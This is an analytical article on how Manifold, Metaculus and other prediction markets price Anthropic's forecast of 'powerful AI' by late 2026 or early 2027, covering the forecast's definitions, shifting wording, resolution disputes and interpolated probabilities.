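# Prediction markets on Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027

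## What Anthropic forecast, and how firmly

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sent the US government its advice on AI policy and said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant AI at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, able to do a remote worker's job on its own for days or weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had introduced the term in an essay the previous October and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Users of forecasting sites have since written questions that let people bet on this forecast or a similar one.

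The probabilities come mainly from two sites, Manifold and Metaculus. On Manifold, users write yes-or-no questions and trade on them with play money. A YES share pays one unit if the answer turns out to be yes and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely expects to profit by buying at 30%, and buying pushes the price up. The user who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves. On Metaculus, users submit a probability or a spread of dates instead of trading, and the site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", roughly a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On both sites, the forecast applies to the question as defined by its written resolution criteria, which can differ a good deal from its title.

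### What counts as powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei chose the term "powerful AI" because he found the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and disliked its science-fiction associations. His definition has six parts. Anthropic (2025) reduced these to four in its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan.

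| Property | Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Anthropic's submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, writing included; can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; the examples are all sciences, mathematics or engineering |
| Computer use | Every interface a remote worker has, used with more skill than the most capable humans | The same interfaces, with no level of skill given |
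| Autonomy | Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a smart employee would | Reasons through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks, asking for feedback when needed |
| Physical world | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Controls laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
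| Scale and speed | Millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | No requirement |
| Teamwork | Copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do | No requirement |

The March 2025 version is easier to satisfy because one very capable system could meet all four of its conditions, whereas Amodei's essay also requires many such systems. Anthropic kept the phrase "country of geniuses" in the submission but didn't specify how many systems that means.

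Both versions include control of laboratory equipment and differ mostly in emphasis. Amodei was explaining that powerful AI does not need a body, while Anthropic made a link to the physical world a requirement.

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that AI systems in 2024 already worked at about 10 to 100 times human speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps twenty. He based the number of copies on the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

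### Three wordings of the date

Amodei and Anthropic put the date in three ways within five months:

- In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and that there were also "ways it could take much longer".
- In the submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

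Anthropic credited the website's sentence to Amodei's essay, but the sentence isn't in the essay. Amodei gave an earliest date and then set timing aside, since his subject was the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. The end of the window also moved, since "late 2026 or 2027" runs to December 2027, while "early 2027" is over by the end of June even on a generous reading.

In November 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined these discrepancies in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and tried to estimate the probability each phrase implies. "We expect" sounded to him like more than 50%, and "could" like a substantial chance, perhaps upwards of 25%. The submission also has a flat statement near the top, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt took to mean maybe 80% by January 2029. Someone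 could believe that and still give early 2027 only a 25% chance. He settled on about 50% as a working figure for what Anthropic meant.

The choice of wording matters a lot to anyone writing a market question. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only an earliest date, so a market could not score it as wrong even if powerful AI arrived in 2040. "We expect", with a closing date, can turn out to be false, so it is the natural sentence to bet on, even though it is the least careful of the three and the furthest from its supposed source.

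A market question on the forecast also needs a deadline. Greenblatt would read "early 2027" as the first third of the year or, charitably, the first half, which makes 30 June 2027 the latest fair deadline. Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would exist, and a company could build it and keep it in-house for months, so a question that requires a public release sets a stricter test than Anthropic's forecast.

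### What Amodei and Clark have said since

The firm version is a little odd, because in the month the essay came out Amodei told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date for powerful AI and not necessarily the most likely one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He described a scenario in which "things get blocked and it doesn't happen for 100 years", though he would "certainly bet in favor of this decade". Bloomberg Law appears to have run the same interview on 18 October 2024 as *Anthropic CEO Thinks AI May Outsmart Most Humans By 2026*, a headline that includes the year but omits most of the caveat.

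The tone had changed by March 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Politico* that "we have this notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark on his blog and added that he tends to ignore such statements from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence US technical policy. Those motives are a fair reason to discount the forecast somewhat, especially as Anthropic made it in a lobbying document, but they don't show that Amodei or Clark disbelieved it.

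Amodei gave a looser window at around the same time. The user jessicata, who compiles AI predictions each year on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying in 2025 that a country of geniuses is something "we're quite likely to get in the next 2-3 years", and lists the remark under 2028. Redwood Research noted in November 2025 that Clark had confirmed in September that something like the original forecast was still Anthropic's view. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at the company with timelines that short, though he thought many people there had only somewhat longer ones.

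*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026, repeated Amodei's six-part definition almost word for word. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as "1–2 years away", or considerably further out, and gave a "decent chance" to the short horizon and a "very strong chance" to the next few years. He mostly extrapolated from past progress. AI systems had improved smoothly for a decade as companies added computing power and training tasks, and AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He thought this feedback loop might, in one to two years, reach the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

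The most informative statement comes from Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, which Fortune (2026) covered in mid-February. Patel read Anthropic's late-2026-or-early-2027 forecast back to Amodei, who did not reject it. Amodei remembered his essay as having said "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote. He called this a hunch and said "I wouldn't be surprised if I'm off by a year or two". He gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, and said it was "more like a 50/50 thing" for one to two years, or "maybe more like one to three".

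Those numbers give a rough estimate of Amodei's odds for the forecast window. If the chance of arrival is the same every month from the date of the interview and adds up to 50% after two years, it comes to about 38% by 30 June 2027. If reaching 50% takes three years, the figure is about 27%. Both figures are lower if more of the chance falls in the later months, as the phrase "one to two years" suggests. So by February 2026 his odds were probably below even, and closer to the submission's "could" than to the website's "we expect".

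His spending plans fit that. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it believed its own forecast. Amodei mostly talked about how long revenue might take to follow the technology, but he also said the country of geniuses might arrive "in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027", in which case a company that had bought for the earlier date would go bankrupt.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's May 2026 prediction of a 60% or better chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028. This is a different event from powerful AI, but a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in computer science and can work alone for weeks should be able to train its successor. It's therefore hard to see how Clark could also give powerful AI anything like a 60% chance of arriving eighteen months sooner.

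In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power) hold for "only a year or two longer". By September, he was calling AI's "exponential" growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, but that remark gives no date for powerful AI.

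Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the March 2025 forecast, but the expected dates have moved later. One to two years from January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028. A year or two from June 2026 means June 2027 to June 2028, which begins just as the original window closes. Amodei sounded at least as confident in June as in January, and arguably more so. If the later statements are the current forecast, its centre is around the end of 2027, and early 2027 is the optimistic end.

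### Does "Nobel-level" require Nobel-level discoveries?

People also disagree about what the AI must be able to do for the forecast to come true. A commenter on jessicata's list found Anthropic's phrasing annoying because it sounds like a prediction of Nobel-level discoveries by early 2027. The commenter read it as a much more modest claim that AI would manage tasks a laureate could do in hours or days, or maybe weeks, whereas prize-winning discoveries take years.

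This reading fits the submission well enough, but it fits the essay less well because the phrase "hours, days, or weeks" is ambiguous. Redwood Research pointed out that it could measure how long a human expert would need for the task or how long the AI runs without help. These differ greatly under Amodei's definition, because a week of running at 10 times human speed is ten weeks of human work, and at 100 times it is nearly two years, before counting any help from other copies. If the phrase means the AI's running time, most of the difference between a long task and a discovery disappears. Anthropic dropped the speed requirement from its submission, so someone who read only that document would have no reason to make this calculation.

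Amodei's other remarks favour the demanding reading. In the essay he wanted readers to picture a virtual biologist that designs experiments and invents methods, and he argued that breakthroughs on the scale of the gene-editing technique CRISPR could come ten times as often with enough researchers of that quality. In the interview with Patel he listed "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR", writing a novel and planning a mission to Mars among the few things he was unsure AI would master, because success at them is hard to verify. He then described a world where AI does every task whose results can be checked but falls short on the rest, and he counted it as one in which "we don't get there", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast about week-long tasks only.

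On the other hand, the essay doesn't require a finished discovery by the deadline. Amodei expected cures and breakthroughs to follow over the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, slowed by experiments and clinical trials that even powerful AI couldn't skip. The best reading is probably that the AI must be *able* to do work of that kind by early 2027, whether or not it has done any yet.

Some vagueness remains. Greenblatt wasn't sure whether "powerful AI" means a single level of capability or a range, in which case the forecast might refer to the bottom of the range and the essay to the middle or top. He also wondered whether "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" means matching one brilliant person or the varied talents of a whole institution. He wrote a stricter version of his own, based on AI that can automate AI research.

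A bet on an ability is hard to settle before the ability has produced results. Amodei's own test, he told Patel, was that "we would know it", as would everyone in the room and everyone in Washington. In February 2026 he thought it very clear that the country of geniuses had not arrived.

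## Questions written about Amodei's and Anthropic's forecasts

Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in November 2025 that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official timeline for AGI. No question on Manifold or Metaculus appears to quote "powerful AI" or "country of geniuses". Four Manifold markets cite forecasts by Amodei. Only one mentions his dates of 2026–27, and its traders are betting on what Anthropic will announce. The busiest of the four is about a remark he made in 2023, before the essay.

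### A poll on the "generally educated human"

In mid-2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years someone might talk to an AI model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". A Manifold user turned the remark into the question *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, with the end of 2025 as the deadline.

The author let other users decide the outcome. After the market closed, they would vote in a week-long poll on the question "Does AGI as smart as a 'generally educated human' currently exist?" The market would resolve YES if the poll result was YES, and NO otherwise.

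The poll was about whether AGI existed, which is quite a different claim from Amodei's description of how a model would come across in conversation. One trader complained that the market combined two questions, whether AI would become a good conversation partner and whether Manifold's users would then call it AGI. Another asked whether the poll would include Amodei's own words, apparently without getting an answer. Asked how educated the human had to be, the market's author suggested the median US citizen but left it to the voters. The deadline was also a little early, since three years from mid-2023 runs to mid-2026.

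Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar argument in the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*. One thought "a generally well-educated human" and a "highly intelligent" person sounded more or less the same. Another thought the first phrase was about talking like a smart human and the second about doing new scientific research. The second commenter seems to be right about the 2023 remark, because Amodei specified a conversation.

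An early comment on the Manifold market mentions a price of 24%. By 25 February 2025 the price was 57%, with 243 traders. It was 43% on 3 April and 49% on 17 May, when there were 260 traders. On 13 December, less than three weeks before the close, it was 7%, with 280 traders.

The price collapsed between May and December even though AI did not get worse. Time was running out, which lowers the price of any question that needs something new to happen, but traders also seem to have changed their minds about what the voters would accept. A stricter market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, required the creation and public announcement of a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. It stood at 5% on 10 April 2025, a week after the poll market stood at 43%. Most of that 43% must therefore have been a bet that voters would accept something well short of the strict definition.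 By 1 November the strict market had fallen about four points, to 1.1%, while the poll market lost 36 points between April and December. The comparison is rough, since different people trade in each market, but views about the technology alone can't easily explain a gap that size.

Some traders had expected this. One bought NO "not because it won't happen, but rather because too few will admit it". Around May 2024, another predicted that people would say the AI of late 2025 wasn't true AGI, even though they would have called it AGI in 2024.

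Neither the poll's result nor the resolution seems to survive in any dated copy of the page. There is a little indirect evidence that the answer was no. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* had a similar poll planned for every January, and on 19 April 2026 its price for 2025 was 3%. But only six people had traded, and 2024 was also still at 3%, so these may just be prices that nobody had corrected.

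Amodei's 2023 forecast, as he worded it, probably came true. In spring 2025, a trader on the strict AGI market linked to a study in which people chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to pose as one, and took the model for the human in 73% of cases. Passing for a person is different from seeming well educated for an hour, and traders on the poll market had counterexamples, such as models that struggled to count small objects in a photo. An interviewer looking for gaps like that would have found some within the hour. But Amodei seems to have had an ordinary conversation in mind, and the models of 2025 did well by that standard, though the market was still on track to resolve NO.

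### A bet on an Anthropic announcement

The market that cites Amodei's "AGI forecast for 2026-27" is Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a page of separate yes-or-no bets ("props") on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or understanding. Its introduction also mentions Elon Musk's prediction that the singularity will come in 2026. One bet is that, before 1 January 2027, Anthropic will officially and publicly claim to have achieved AGI. There are matching bets for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI.

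On 7 March 2026, the Anthropic bet stood at 12%, and Manifold listed six traders for the whole page. All four companies had exactly the same probability that day, which suggests that hardly anyone had thought about how they differ. The Anthropic bet was at 11% on 10 March, with ten traders on the page, and at 14% on 9 May, with eleven. By 9 May, they had traded about 2,800 units of play money across the seven bets then on the page, less than three times what Manifold gives a new user.

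An AI manages the page. Users type commands to propose a new bet, ask what a bet means or submit evidence that one should resolve, and the AI searches the web and the social network X before it replies. When a user asked what counts as announcing AGI, the AI set these conditions for Anthropic:

- An authorised representative, such as Amodei, must make the claim through an official channel, for instance the company's blog, a press release or a verified company account.
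- The statement must say explicitly that Anthropic has achieved or developed AGI.
- Anthropic's own definition of AGI applies.
- Rumours and claims by third parties don't count.

These rules are clearer than most, but the AI made mistakes in writing them. As an example of Anthropic's definition of AGI, it gave high levels on the company's "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the levels set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous, not what counts as AGI. For a bet on an international agreement to restrict AI research, the AI wrote a title that requires the United States and China to sign, but its rules accept any two of eight countries. A treaty signed only by France and Germany would satisfy the rules but not the title.

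Even with perfect rules, the Anthropic bet would be a poor proxy for the forecast. It closes at the end of 2026, so it leaves out the "early 2027" part of the window. It also requires the word "AGI," which Amodei dislikes. If Anthropic announced a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without calling it AGI, the bet, read strictly, would resolve NO even though the forecast had come true.

The price also points to the opposite problem. On 9 May 2026, when the Anthropic bet stood at 14%, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3%, with 309 traders. At face value, an announcement by Anthropic alone was more than four times as likely as AGI itself. Traders may have expected a premature claim, which would be a reasonable worry about any AI company. But with so few people trading on the Anthropic bet, the 14% may not mean much, and it would be a mistake to read it as the market's probability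 for Amodei's forecast.

### Who decides, and how they can get it wrong

Amodei himself could settle another Manifold market on one of his forecasts. He had said in an interview that AI might become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* used the first year of that range as its deadline. It would resolve YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that AI models had met the condition well enough. One trader wrote that Amodei's power to settle the market was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

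That trader had a point, because a chief executive can claim something before it is true. In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, articles reported him as saying that this was already true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that the articles summarized his remarks reasonably but concluded that the claim was false. A market resolved by his statement could have paid out on YES when the correct answer was still NO.

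A company might claim AGI early because the publicity could attract customers and investors. It might also keep quiet, for example to avoid alarming regulators or to use a powerful system in-house before competitors know about it. Outsiders have no obvious way to tell which it will do, so a low price in a market on an AGI announcement might mean that traders doubt the technology or only that they expect the company not to announce it.

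Even a fairly plain statement may not settle a forecasting question. By December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "we built AGIs" and that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to a second-hand account in A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026). Yet Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, which drew 107 forecasters, resolved No. Under the rules of the Manifold props, such a remark would count only if OpenAI made it through an official channel. Most people would probably say that Altman had claimed AGI, at least loosely, but someone who bet on that reading would have lost.

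A poll avoids relying on the company. The user behind the yearly AGI poll argued that future voters should decide what the term means, because nobody knows which of the many proposed criteria people will end up adopting. This works for predicting how people will use a word, but it works badly for checking a forecast made in 2024 or 2025. Voters can raise the standard as AI improves, so the forecast could be judged wrong even though the AI it described has arrived. They could also lower the standard and vote yes after a very impressive product launch.

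Voters may have money at stake as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency, settles its questions by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so they try to vote with the majority. The true answer is usually the natural one to agree on when the question is who won an election. This works much less well for "Does AGI exist?", because honest people disagree about the facts and the definition. Nobody on Manifold loses anything by voting with the minority in a poll, but the "generally educated human" market had no rule against traders voting in the poll that would decide their own bets.

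The remaining option is to trust one person's judgment. Manifold usually lets a market's author decide, while Kalshi, another betting site, has a member of staff do it. Manifold's founders admitted early on that there are "so many ways for this mechanism to go wrong", since an author can be dishonest or see things differently from the traders. Moderators can overturn a bad decision, but that's most useful when the right answer is obvious. Authors also leave, as the creator of the strict AGI-before-2026 market did. They had deleted their account by March 2025, and traders then had to discuss which rules should apply.

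People can honestly disagree about whether a forecast came true, even when it includes a number. In *Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong discussion of his 90% forecast, one user graded it "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A reader objected that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and probably what Amodei meant. The first user replied that anyone could write a script to produce huge numbers of lines, which wouldn't be interesting to count. Both positions are sensible, and a market on the forecast could have resolved either way depending on which of the two had written it.

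The best-designed of the four Amodei markets still relies on judgment. Amodei had warned a US Senate subcommittee of a substantial risk that, in two to three years, AI could supply all the missing steps in making biological weapons. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* has a deadline at the end of 2026 and stood at 64% on 14 October 2025, with 20 traders. Its creator ruled that internal experiments with a private model could be enough for the market to resolve YES, but that a high-level plan without the important details would not be.

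A trader, AdamK, objected that labs probably wouldn't announce such a result, and that the public might hear only that new models had a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help. The author agreed that such a statement would be too vague for YES, but would lean towards YES if a lab reported rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge. The resolution therefore still depends on what companies disclose, and if they disclose nothing, the market could resolve NO even though a lab's model has the capability.

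A question on Anthropic's forecast would have the same weakness. The author's judgment still looks like the best of the three methods, provided the author writes down the tests in advance and accepts evidence from unreleased models. An author can at least test for the abilities Anthropic listed, whereas the existing polls and announcement bets depend on whether people are willing to say "AGI".

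## General AGI questions used as proxies

People looking for odds on Anthropic's forecast usually rely on general AGI questions because the markets that cite Amodei are small or depend on what a company announces. The general questions have far more participants, with more than 300 traders on Manifold's question about AGI before 2027 and about 1,900 forecasters on the larger of Metaculus's two AGI questions. They also predate Anthropic's March 2025 submission, so they show how opinion changed around that time.

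The drawback is that a system could be AGI without being powerful AI, or vice versa. One trader on Manifold said OpenAI's o3 would write a better essay than a 16-year-old or win a maths contest, but the teenager could beat Pokémon a lot faster. The trader thought AGI should mean at least human level in everything. By that standard, a system could outdo Nobel laureates in most fields and still not be AGI because it was worse than people at a video game. A system that only matched an ordinary person at every mental task would be AGI but not powerful AI.

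### Manifold's yearly series

The strict AGI-before-2026 market belongs to *Will we get AGI before…?*, a series by a user called RemNi with one market for each year up to 2048, all under the same rules. The AI must be able to do intellectual tasks that include planning, abstract thinking, learning quickly and learning from experience. A market resolves YES if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before 1 January of the year in its title. RemNi told traders early on that no existing list of criteria seemed quite right, and planned to link to a good one or write one, but deleted the account without adding one.

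That left Manifold's moderators to work out what the rules meant. By 11 April 2025, one of them had proposed that the series should copy a market about a demanding Turing test, in which judges chat with an AI and with real people and try to tell them apart. Many traders disliked the idea. One argued that judges would fill the test with trick questions that many humans would fail too. Another pointed out that the big labs try to stop their models deceiving people, so a market based on a test of deception would resolve a year or two late.

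The alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI that can take over a remote job much as a new employee would. The moderator expected this standard would be harder to meet than the Turing test, and disclosed on Manifold that they were betting heavily on NO.

On 2 November 2025 the moderators tied the series to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, a market that the same moderator had written and bet in. If this baseline market resolves NO for a given year and all earlier years, the matching market in the series resolves NO. A YES in the baseline isn't enough to resolve the matching market YES, because the moderators will then "dig into the nitty gritty".

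The baseline market was a weak basis for comparison on 30 October 2025, when it had 40 traders, an unfinished definition and a warning in capital letters not to trade yet. Under the draft definition, AGI arrives when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer the AI, setting aside legal, ethical and publicity reasons to hire a person. Only a rare superstar, hired at enormous expense, would do better work. The AI doesn't need to be publicly released, but the market's author would be inclined to doubt a company's unsupported claim to have it. Physical skills don't matter, and a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count.

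This is closer to Anthropic's forecast than RemNi's wording was, since Anthropic also had a remote worker's job in mind. It is unclear how good the worker must be. The author later adopted a Google DeepMind paper's definition of AGI but had not chosen among its "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" levels. An AI at the virtuoso level in everything sounds a lot like powerful AI, but one at the competent level would be well short of a Nobel laureate.

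One trader objected that the remote-worker standard was too weak for the series, because an AI could replace a programmer without being able to learn from experience. The moderators could still require that ability after a YES on the baseline.

### A price for the middle of 2027

Every market in the series ends with a calendar year, while Anthropic's window, read generously, ends on 30 June 2027. The prices on either side give an estimate for that date. Call the price for AGI before 2027 P27 and the price for AGI before 2028 P28. The chance that AGI has not arrived is then 1 − P27 at the end of 2026 and 1 − P28 a year later. If the monthly chance of arrival is constant within 2027, the chance of no AGI shrinks by the same factor in each half of the year, which gives this estimate for arrival by mid-2027:

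1 − √((1 − P27)(1 − P28))

On 9 May 2026, the latest date with prices for both years, Manifold traders put the chance of AGI at 3% before 2027 and 15% before 2028. The midpoint gives an estimate of about 9% for mid-2027. The true figure should be between the two prices and is probably a little below 9%. The prices imply a chance of about 0.4% a month for the rest of 2026 and 1.1% a month in 2027, so traders seem to expect the rate to rise.

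The odds were much higher thirteen months earlier. On 3 April 2025, four weeks after Anthropic's submission, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 25% and the before-2027 market at 15%. Interpolating between them gives about 20% for AGI by mid-2027.

They had been higher still at the start of 2025, when the before-2028 market was at 47%. The only record of the before-2027 price from those weeks is an undated trade on Manifold, which moved it from 35% to 30% and appears next to a comment about o3. AGI before 2026 was at 14% when AGI before 2028 was at 47%, and the same formula gives a similar figure, 32%, for AGI before 2027. If about 30% is right, the estimate for mid-2027 was around 40%, not far below the 50% that Greenblatt took Anthropic to mean.

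Amodei's remarks in February 2026 implied a probability of roughly 27% to 38% for powerful AI by mid-2027. On 22 February, Manifold traders put AGI before 2027 at 5%. AGI before 2028 stood at 15% in both December and May. If it was also at 15% in February, the traders' estimate for mid-2027 was about 10%, roughly a third of Amodei's.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus asks when the first "general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Manifold's baseline market summarizes the criteria, which a single system has to meet while also being able to explain what it does:

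- It passes a Turing test in which experts in AI interview it for at least two hours, alongside people with PhD-level knowledge of a science or technical subject.
- It controls a robot that puts together a model car using the instructions written for people.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%.
- It gets at least 90% on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, at the first attempt.

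This question is an awkward proxy because its robotics test requires assembling a kit by hand, while powerful AI as Anthropic describes it needs no body. Powerful AI could therefore exist for some time before any robot was dexterous enough to pass. The MMLU requirement is far too easy for a forecast about AI that matches Nobel laureates. OpenAI's GPT-4o already averaged 88.7% by early 2025.

Metaculus's other question is about the first "weakly general" system. One of its criteria involves the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, and restricts training on SAT questions. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that any developer would remove those questions just to satisfy Metaculus. The forecast date must therefore depend partly on when someone runs a valid test, which has little to do with how capable AI is.

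The median date for general AI on Metaculus was around the middle of 2030 in early 2025 and 8 November 2030 in July 2026. For weakly general AI, the July 2026 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 23 September 2026 and a median of 3 September 2027. If the chance grows steadily between those two dates, it reaches about 46% by the end of June 2027. General AI had a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028. If that chance grows steadily from July 2026, it reaches about 15% by mid-2027, somewhat more than Manifold's 9% in May, even though the Metaculus question also requires robotic capabilities.

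Powerful AI probably belongs somewhere between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but Metaculus's dates are too inconsistent to show where. Its forecasters' median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but the inconsistency is a reason not to take any one of these dates too seriously.

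Kalshi and Polymarket offer real-money bets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. In early 2025, the odds that it would do so that year were 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% for the following year. These prices have the same weakness as the bet on an Anthropic announcement, and they are about OpenAI, not Anthropic.

### How much of the fall is the deadline

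Some of the fall in these prices comes from time running out rather than from changed views about the technology. If the monthly chance of AGI stays constant, a price that starts at p0 should follow this path:

p = 1 − (1 − p0)^(time left / original time)

In an invented example, a price of 30% with 23 months left should fall to about 12% with 8 months left if traders' views stay the same. It would be wrong to describe that fall as a loss of confidence.

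The table applies the formula to the before-2027 market step by step. It uses the approximate opening price from early 2025 and assumes a date of 1 February.

| Date | Price for AGI before 2027 | Price expected if only time had passed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% | – |
| 3 April 2025 | 15% | 28% |
| 17 May 2025 | 18% | 14% |
| 13 September 2025 | 6% | 15% |
| 22 February 2026 | 5% | 4% |
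| 9 May 2026 | 3% | 4% |

The approaching deadline explains the market's whole fall after September 2025. If the monthly chance of AGI stayed constant, the 6% of 13 September would become 3% by 9 May, which is where the market stood. The deadline also explains the fall since April 2025 in the longer market, on AGI before 2028, because 25% should have become 16% by May 2026 and the price was 15%. The rest of the decline came in two drops, one in the first months of 2025 and the other between mid-May and mid-September.

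Traders became more doubtful that AGI would arrive before 2029. The probability on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* fell from 50% on 3 April 2025 to 29% on 18 April 2026, while the passing of time alone would have lowered it only to 39%.

### Why traders lost confidence in 2025

When someone on Manifold asked why the price had dropped, another trader replied that excitement had been very high after OpenAI announced o3, then faded as people used newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and found progress less dramatic than technology leaders had been saying. This explanation fits the summer drop well but the spring drop poorly because, as the same trader noticed, the price had already fallen before o3 was released on 16 April.

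A third trader suggested that people had realized RemNi was gone and that the moderators would be more conservative. This explanation fits the timing better, since RemNi had left by March. Comments on the before-2026 market also offer some direct evidence for it. One person there was betting NO on the assumption that the market would resolve YES only once AGI was obvious to the "man-in-the-street".

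But the price barely moved when the rules formally changed. Manifold put AGI before 2028 at 15% on 29 October 2025, four days before the moderators tied the series to the baseline market. It was at 14% two days after the change and back at 15% by 14 December. Traders may have priced in the stricter judging months earlier, or they may never have cared much about it.

Spring prices for AGI before 2028 fell from 47% to 25%, while those for AGI before 2029 fell only from 57% to 50%. Traders seem to have moved their expected date for AGI back by about a year, which could reflect expectations of either a stricter judge or slower progress.

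Metaculus offers a partial check, because RemNi's departure and Manifold's play money can't have affected its forecasts. In early 2025 its forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2026, close to what Manifold's traders thought. In July 2026 their 25% date was 20 months away, slightly closer than at the start of 2025, so any confidence they lost in 2025 had returned. Manifold's May 2026 prices implied a 25% date of about September 2028, 28 months away. At least some of Manifold's pessimism is therefore probably specific to Manifold, though two months of AI news between the readings could explain part of the gap.

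Play money explains less than it seems to. A bet ties up a trader's money until the market resolves or the trader sells. One commenter thought the only reasonable bet was to put everything on NO, but wished they had more play money and the patience to wait. Suppose, for example, that the price is 30% and a trader believes the true chance is 20%. A NO share costs 0.70 and is worth 0.80 on average, a gain of 14%. That is about 7% a year if the trader holds the share for 23 months, and 22% a year if they hold it for 8 months.

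People who expect NO therefore have more reason to bet as the deadline approaches, and the 30% of early 2025 may have been too high because they were staying away. Their return should lower the price gradually, though, and the market had two sharp drops. Tied-up money also tends to keep very low prices from falling further, because a NO share bought at 97 can gain at most 3, so the 3% of May 2026 is, if anything, too high. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported that a Manifold user had noticed the same problem at the other end of the scale, where it is hard for prices to get close to 100%.

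The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of stricter judging, which mattered more in spring, and disappointment with AI progress, which mattered more in summer. Traders who sold in summer 2025 because AI seemed to be stalling probably misread the trend, though they could still win their bets. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

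### Do the prices set an upper limit?

These prices are an upper limit on the probability of powerful AI only if each market would resolve YES in every case where powerful AI exists by its deadline. There are several ways a market might not, even though outdoing Nobel laureates sounds harder than matching an ordinary person.

RemNi's market could stay at NO if powerful AI were developed in secret, because its rules require a public announcement. RemNi's definition of AGI also includes learning from experience, which neither Amodei nor Anthropic listed as a property of powerful AI. This difference may matter more. In February 2026 a trader on Manifold linked to a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. Later that month an account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 posted that they were not AGI, mainly because they had no persistent learning and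 had to rebuild their working memory from notes. A much better model with the same limitation might qualify as powerful AI and still leave the market at NO.

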